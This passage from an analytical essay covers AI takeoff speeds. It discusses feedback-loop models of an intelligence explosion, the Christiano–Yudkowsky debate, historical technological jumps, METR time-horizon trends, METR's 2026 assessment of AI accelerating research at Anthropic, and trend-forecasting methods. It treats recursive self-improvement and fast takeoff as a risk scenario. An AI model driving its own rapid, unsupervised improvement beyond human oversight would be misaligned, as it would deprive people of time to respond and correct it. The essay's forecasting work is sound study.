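| 0.2 | 4.5-fold | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.2-fold | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.1-fold | 4.3 | 7.3 | 14.7 |
| 0 | 4.0-fold | 5.0 | 10.0 | Never |

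Halving δ roughly doubles the time to the end point, and reducing it to zero removes the end point. If β is 0.5, the four rows correspond to returns to software research of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The published range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4.

The first year of data would not help much in telling the four cases apart. Growth in that year ranges from 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold across the cases, while Epoch AI's estimate of the actual yearly gain in software efficiency ranges from 2-fold to 50-fold. By the time a difference in δ became obvious in the data, much of the warning time would have passed.

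Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the same sensitivity in words. He imagined an AI that rewrites its own program and whose progress either sustains itself or stalls. He guessed that the AI would stall short of human ability, then rapidly pass it in "a sharp snap upwards". He granted repeatedly that the stall might come at the human level instead, and he thought it could last for years.

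The end point is the most sensitive number in the table, but it matters least because no real system would reach it. The time to reach a 1,000-fold gain varies only from 2.9 to 5.0 years, so a forecaster who cares about a particular level of ability can do fairly well without knowing δ, at least if that level is not too far off.

The speed at that date is much harder to predict. Going from a 1,000-fold gain to a millionfold gain takes just under nine months when δ is 0.2, and five years when it is zero. So two forecasters could agree to within a couple of years on when AI will reach a milestone, and still disagree about whether governments would have months or years to respond to what came next. A new paradigm could also change δ, which the calculation assumes is fixed.

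### Whether a smooth total makes up for changing parts

The best reply to the argument about extrapolation is that an overall trend can stay smooth while the technologies behind it change. Computing is the standard example. Each of the successive technologies Kurzweil describes had its own S-curve, but computing power per dollar kept rising through all of them, so a forecaster could extend the overall trend without knowing which technology would come next.

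This also largely answers Popper. Kurzweil guessed wrong about the next technology and was too optimistic about the pace, but he was right that computing would keep getting rapidly cheaper.

Progress in a field is steady when it combines many small, independent advances. If a field averaged 100 equal advances a year, arriving at random, its yearly progress would typically vary by about 10%, compared with about 50% if it averaged four. AI software may be closer to the second case, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of its efficiency gain to the switch to transformers. But transformers still produced years of fairly steady progress, because their advantage grew with the size of training runs.

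Modis responded to Kurzweil's chain of technologies by arguing that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He wrote that products replace one another faster as growth approaches that ceiling, and that when new versions of a computer appear three times as often as before, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. This rule may not be reliable, because companies can also release products more often when competition increases or development becomes easier. Kurzweil accepted that there must be a final ceiling but thought growth would reach it only after the singularity. The smooth growth recorded so far is consistent with both views.

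A smooth total also doesn't show how strong the feedback is, since every row of the table in the previous part is smooth. It has no bearing on Vinge's argument either, because an accurate forecast of the world's computing power in 2040 would not predict what the minds running on it would choose to do.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The longest dispute over whether AI progress will be smooth is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. It continues a debate Yudkowsky had with Hanson in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises both sides.

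Christiano expects continuous progress and makes a testable prediction: world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it doubles in any one-year interval. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, so he expects a period of extraordinary growth before growth becomes extreme. His main reason is that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been useful. The same reasoning applies to Good's loop, since AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

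Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in jumps, with transformative AI coming from a new discovery and not from a larger version of GPT-3. He pointed out that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly, not by giving the last failed one four times the wingspan. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was likewise a new kind of bomb, and no slightly worse nuclear weapon came before it as a warning.

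He also thought that people might identify a smooth measure only in hindsight. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the year it rose from 5 to 15 would produce a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it rose from 66 to 200 would change society completely. People living through this would not see it as gradual, even though the rate of improvement was constant.

Much of the argument was about chimpanzee brains, which have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkey brains and about a quarter as many as human brains. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees changed little, while the step from chimpanzees to humans led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave large and easy improvements unused, just as a company that had never had a sales department could raise its sales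 enormously by opening one. AI developers, by contrast, are trying hard to make their systems useful and would not overlook something so valuable. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but still expected a fast change once AI began to redesign itself. Christiano's reply is persuasive about improvements that developers can see how to make, but less so about a new paradigm, which they may fail to find however badly they want it.

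Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that their forecasts would ultimately differ on whether a fast doubling of world output will come after a doubling that takes four times as long. In a 2021 exchange between them, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden end. That pattern would be rare. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only one, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Any figure for world output in those times is a rough guess.

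World output, however, is a flawed test of whether AI itself progresses smoothly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* observes that AI starts as a small part of the economy, so it could develop gradually and barely affect total output until just before it takes over. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy grows at a constant rate and everything else grows by 3% a year. If AI's part triples every year, total output rises 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and Christiano wins. If it quadruples every year, output rises only 1.7-fold in those four years, and he loses, even though AI's growth is just as smooth.

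The result of the test would also come very late. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano offered to concede earlier, for example if world output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Apart from that, he and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would be settled before what Christiano called "the end of days".

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement with a deadline, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

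Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this evidence alone. Without a gold medal, the same observer would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. As another reason for caution, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved at the time.

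AI research would be a better place to look, because the effects should appear there long before they show up in world output. So far there has been a mediocre stage, as Christiano predicted, but it has moved fast. AI went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it within half a year, and someone who checked once a year could have missed the steps in between. Christiano's view would gain support if research kept speeding up roughly in line with AI's growing share of the work. Yudkowsky's would gain more if a single new design suddenly made research several times faster at a laboratory whose staff and chips had hardly changed.

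## How often trends have jumped, in technology generally and in AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how often technology advances in jumps. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including building height, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and found at least one very large jump in about a third of them.

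### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to get as far. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are a clear case. Between 1911 and 1986 the highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from about 4 to 35 degrees above absolute zero, or about 0.41 degrees a year. In early 1987 a new ceramic raised the record to 93 degrees. At the old rate that would have taken

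(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 140 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of earlier progress and large if it equals at least 100 years. It calls a jump robust if the data clearly depart from the past trend, since a gap in old records can look like a jump. The group found 88 jumps of at least moderate size, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one invention can raise several measures at once.

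*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports only ten events that produced a jump that was both large and robust. One was the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to less than a day, although the cable failed within a month. The first nuclear weapons were another. They released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, whereas chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve a few-fold. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar, so whether nuclear weapons count as a jump depends on the measure.

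These numbers probably exaggerate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts started from technologies suggested as possible cases, did some quick research, and studied the promising ones in depth. A rougher survey of 50 technologies rated 12 as having had a big jump. Its author guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with about 32% in AI Impacts' study, and even 8% may be too high.

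The method also requires choosing a shape for the earlier trend. Suppose a record rose from 10 to 20 over a century and then jumped to 35. If the old trend was a straight line, gaining 0.1 a year, the jump equals 150 years of progress and counts as large. It equals only 81 years, and counts as moderate, if the old trend was exponential, doubling every century.

Past jumps are limited evidence about a singularity, mainly because a trend can jump without progressing any faster afterwards. The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure reached about 135 kelvin in 1993 and rose little over the next three decades. An intelligence explosion would require progress to speed up and stay faster, and there is some evidence of this in recent AI data.

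### The break of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had changed pace, using four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

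A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers compared the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. The pair of lines did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast.

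The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would have been hard to detect.

Three measures out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning works well in such fields, and progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test cannot distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration.

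The most likely cause of the 2024 break is a new training method that people invented, rather than Good's feedback loop, because AI agents were then too weak to do much AI research. The break roughly doubled the pace of progress. It was a regime change, but a modest one compared with the replacement of hand-written rules by neural networks.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure in which the break appears. METR began with 170 tasks in software and research, ranging from a few seconds of work to many hours. It paid skilled people to do them, recorded how long they took, and had 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025 attempt the same tasks. For each model METR then fitted a curve of the form

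chance of success = σ(s × log₂(h ÷ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function used for the capability index. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon and an s of 0.6 succeeds on 77% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 23% of those that take four hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the time the model spends on it, which is often much less.

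In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years, which is slightly more than a threefold rise each year. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate lay between one and four doublings a year. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these estimates for later models and some earlier ones:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
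|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, a doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 it grew 18-fold in 14 months, a doubling every 3.4 months. After METR updated its tasks in early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* reported a similar result, with the horizon growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

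The post predicted that the faster pace would be temporary and that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that part tenfold while its total training compute grows by only 9%. The next tenfold increase would nearly double the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

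Not all errors in the time horizon affect the trend. If METR's tasks were all easier than real work by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and the longest tasks are the hardest to get right because few people have the skill and patience to spend days on a test. METR added longer tasks in its update and removed some flawed ones. By November 2026, the capabilities that matter for AI research were "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

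### Breaks that depend on the scale

The choice of scale can make steady progress look like acceleration or a slowdown. Suppose a developer's time horizon doubles every six months, starting from one hour. With s at 0.6, its models do as follows on a test made up entirely of eight-hour tasks:

| Years | Time horizon | Score on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 23% |
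| 1 | 4 hours | 35% |
| 1.5 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 65% |
| 2.5 | 32 hours | 77% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 86% |

Progress accelerates throughout the period when plotted in hours, but forms a straight line when the hours are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The same models' gains in test scores speed up until the middle of the period and then slow down. These differences come from the choice of measure, not from any change in the developer's research.

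Capability indexes have this problem too. The meaning of a ten-point gain depends on the statistical model behind the index. IQ scores are similar, since it isn't obvious that going from 115 to 130 is the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. Benchmark designers also react to new AI models, and developers react to new benchmarks, which may affect the shape of the trend.

We can partly test whether a stretched scale caused a break by comparing developers. If it did, their trends should all bend at about the same score, even if they reached it at different times. OpenAI's trend on Epoch's index bent in 2024. Anthropic's bent in late 2025, when its models scored well above the level at which OpenAI's trend had bent. A stretched scale alone probably can't explain both breaks.

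Adding up steady trends can also create an apparent acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a bigger part of the total. If one company earns 9 and grows 3-fold a year, and another earns 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243 over three years. Its yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 6.9-fold, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

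### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models as well as released ones, though METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

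METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for the work for free. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

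The interval reflects the scatter of the data around the trend lines, but not METR's choices about which data to use and how to fit them. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. The other is that rival developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is.

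METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The judgement draws on the 1.9 figure and on evidence METR could not publish. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the change in late 2025.

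The 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all progress. On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the true ratio is 1.4, AI adds only 0.32. METR did not measure the share directly, because that would have required comparing Anthropic with a similar company that was not using AI.

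METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because a rival would value a list of what works in AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence removed. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations,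 so reading it would probably not have settled the matter for everyone.

### Was it reasoning models again?

nostalgebraist offered the simplest alternative explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the others, and so set the pace for the industry. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they had a break of about the same size, and Anthropic then took the lead.

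Each company has doubled its pace once, so the industry has not sped up twice, to four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing AI research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough to do it. If large-scale reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's pace, it could have done the same for Anthropic a year later.

This objection is strong because it explains two breaks of similar size with one known cause. Its weak point is the timing, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the company's trend turned. The explanation holds only if Anthropic was slow to apply the method on a large scale, and outsiders do not know whether it was.

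METR's conclusion is partly compatible with the objection, since METR also thought factors other than AI had influenced the change in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, stresses the difference between what started the faster pace and what sustains it. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reads it as finding that AI is the main reason progress is still fast. The evidence Anthropic removed includes METR's grounds for that finding. A faster pace that lasts a year does not by itself suggest that AI is the cause, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024.

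### Or one unusually large model?

Another possibility is that Anthropic's trend contains a jump in level. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, apparently part of a new class of models larger than Opus, its previous best. On a graph of public models alone, you can draw a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A bigger model could produce such a step without any change in how fast researchers work.

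In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue to improve at the faster rate after Mythos. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier to METR's 1.9.

A jump could still account for part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One version, with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted the data quite well. When the faster trend started ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to use the new model, the ratio was 1.69.

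The two descriptions can cover the same data and still lead to different forecasts. The recent trend on METR's graph rises about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate, so the old trend must have risen about 15 points a year. A year's gain of 29 points could all be steady progress, or it could be 25 points of steady progress, at 1.63 times the old rate, plus a single jump of 4. Under the first description we should expect another 29 points next year, and under the second only 25 unless there is another jump.

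METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which is evidence against the idea that Mythos was simply a bigger training run. One outside estimate put Mythos's training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly on the industry's long-term trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own trend. But dprkay pointed out that METR's statement might apply only to the change in slope, which would still allow a jump.

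dprkay's own guess was that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, but that the speed-up for much of 2026 was nearer 1.5. The data cannot rule out noise either. There are few models, the uncertainty in each score is large, and AECI depends on benchmarks that are close to their maximum.

Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted on the causes of the acceleration mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. dprkay guessed that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Hiring at a steady rate would also have driven the earlier trend, so it would not by itself cause a break in that trend, but faster hiring might. Another researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic removed that explanation from the published text.

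### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra works backwards from the result. Suppose software and training compute each used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress must triple to double the total:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

If software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, it must become 2.5 times as fast. In the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights on compute and labour, research speed grows only with the square root of labour, so making software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes about 6 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take 10 times as much. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes outside.

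Anthropic staff told METR informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, so the numbers agree. The agreement is less impressive given the earlier survey answer, that Claude made engineers four times as productive. With that figure, the same formula would make software progress twice as fast and total progress only 1.5 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions can support either estimate, depending on which staff report is closer to the truth.

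A sceptic can also use this arithmetic against the conclusion. If a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity seems implausible, then AI has probably not doubled the pace of progress, and something else must explain the AECI scores. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research and research is only one of the inputs to progress.

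People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, but METR (2026) reported in February that the trials had become less reliable. Programmers who expect large benefits are reluctant to do any of their tasks without AI, so the trials are left with the people and tasks that benefit least. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

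### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more objective numbers, though none directly measures the pace of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because more code is not necessarily better code.

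Other figures from the same period measure what the models can do. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a regular internal test, each new model tries to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are large improvements on tasks with clear measures of success, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best.

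The estimate that AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August comes closest to describing research as a whole. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures AI's share of the work rather than how much faster research goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only a third faster. The figure could also understate AI's effect, since people who lead a task can still finish it much faster with AI's help.

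Anthropic's public statements about speed were cautious until autumn. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

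The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The policy compares current progress with the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and applies if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then.

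### Consequences for the compute bottleneck

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the result is evidence about how far compute limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strictest views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. If ρ were below about −0.63 in the formula for research effort, with equal weights on compute and labour, extra labour alone could never make research three times as fast. That excludes the lower part of the range economists have estimated, but not the −0.4 that Epoch AI's researchers used. Davidson always thought a shortage of compute was more likely to slow research later on, which the new evidence does not exclude. METR foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details.

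People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration must also revise their views. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI contributed little, ordinary research effort, or a method such as reinforcement learning, must produce more progress than past data suggested. Davidson points out that this would also strengthen the feedback loop, because each unit of AI systems' effort would achieve more once they take over the research, provided the new methods are still yielding gains by then.

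## How forecasters work when a trend may change

Anthropic's faster pace may last, fade or increase further, and anyone forecasting AI in late 2026 has to choose a date without knowing which. Forecasting methods differ mainly in whether they let a trend change and in what they use as evidence about the change.

### Extending a trend with honest errors

The simplest method is to assume that a trend will continue, and to work out how wrong such forecasts usually are. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, because each year's change starts from wherever the last shock left the cost. The expected squared error of a forecast is then roughly

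σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The τ comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year and never cancels.

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every year on average, the typical shock is 0.3 doublings, and the forecaster has five years of data.

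| Years ahead | Central forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | a factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 32-fold | a factor of 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | a factor of 3.1 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | a factor of 8 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. Good years tend to follow good years, which makes errors larger than those in the table. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the theory implies.

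The method assumes a constant drift. Its error ranges still reflect some changes of pace, because the histories of the 53 technologies include a few. But none of those technologies could take over the research that improved it, so their record may understate how far AI could depart from its trend.

Forecasters also have to decide which years of data to use. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record. At these rates, a horizon of three hours in August 2025 would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in 2.1, 2.9 or 3.3 years. The horizon rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling twice in about six months, which was faster than any of the three rates.

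Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly all of them underestimated it, including his own figures for a "continuation of trend". Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But this was a single episode in which progress sped up. If progress had slowed down, the cautious forecasters would probably have been the most accurate.

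### Finding a break and measuring what follows

A forecaster who suspects a break in a trend can test for one. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. It compares a single line through all the data with separate lines before and after a chosen date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, n is the number of data points, and k is the number of constants in each line, here 2. If 20 points give an S of 300, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 160, F is 7. If there were no break, F would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so a value of 7 would be good evidence of a break.

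Chow's test works only if the forecaster picks the date without looking at the data. A forecaster who tries 20 dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has up to a 64% chance of finding a "break" in a steady series. The risk is lower in practice because neighbouring dates give similar results. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates, with stricter thresholds to allow for the search.

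Finding a break in a trend is much easier than measuring the new slope. On METR's graph, Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. Suppose 29 is the true new rate, the company produces a model every three months, and each score has a random error of about 3 points. The table shows how well a forecaster could then estimate the new rate, and how long a gain of 60 points would take.

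| Models since the break | Time covered | 95% range for the new rate | Years to gain 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 12 to 46 points a year | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| 4 | 9 months | 18 to 40 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| 8 | 21 months | 25 to 33 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 12 | 33 months | 27 to 31 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

At 29 points a year, the company gains 60 points in just over two years, so the event happens before the estimate becomes precise. These ranges also assume that the forecaster knows the date of the break and can estimate the size of the random errors from earlier models. If the forecaster has to estimate the errors from the four new models alone, the range of 18 to 40 widens to between 6 and 52, which includes the old rate.

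In 2007 Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that keeping some of the data from before a break can make forecasts more accurate, even though those data are biased. James Stock and Mark Watson (1996) tested 76 American economic series and found widespread instability, but methods that adapted to it did little better than methods that ignored it. Epoch AI had more success with its separate trend lines for reasoning models, but only in forecasts six months ahead. A forecaster who uses such lines still has to assume that the trend will not break again.

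### Growth models with room for a new regime

Some economists have looked for a pattern in past breaks in growth trends. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted a series of growth modes to rough estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once they farmed. In the industrial mode it would eventually double every 6.3 years. Output therefore grew about 246 times as fast in the farming mode as in the hunting mode, and the industrial rate would be 144 times the farming rate. If a new mode brought a similar jump in the growth rate, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

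Hanson's doubling time for industry is shorter than any the world economy has sustained. Applying the same ratios to the actual doubling time of about 25 years gives a new mode in which output doubles every one to two months, which would still be extraordinary. Each earlier mode increased output by a factor of a few hundred before the next began. Output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within a century.

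Unlike a simple extrapolation, this method treats a change of trend as normal. But it is based on only two transitions, and the data for both are guesswork. It also includes nothing about AI, chips or algorithms, so it can't show whether the acceleration at Anthropic is the start of a new mode.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the same history with a single process. In his model, the growth rate of world output is roughly proportional to output raised to a power B, which he estimated at about 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster. Random shocks push output above or below this path, and because higher output speeds up growth, a run of positive shocks can make the acceleration come much earlier. The Industrial Revolution could therefore be a lucky stretch of a process that was always speeding up, rather than the start of a new regime.

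The median year in which Roodman's model reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman did not take infinity literally, and recent growth fits the model badly. Without the shocks, the time left is

1 ÷ (B × growth rate)

At about 3% growth a year, that is 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or 61 years. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have had to grow at nearly 7% a year in 2020. Roodman also compared growth in each period with what the earlier data implied, and found that it was surprisingly fast in the nineteenth century and surprisingly slow in recent decades. We cannot tell from world output alone whether the slowdown is a run of bad luck, as it would be under the model, or a sign that the process changed.

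### A base rate for something that has never happened

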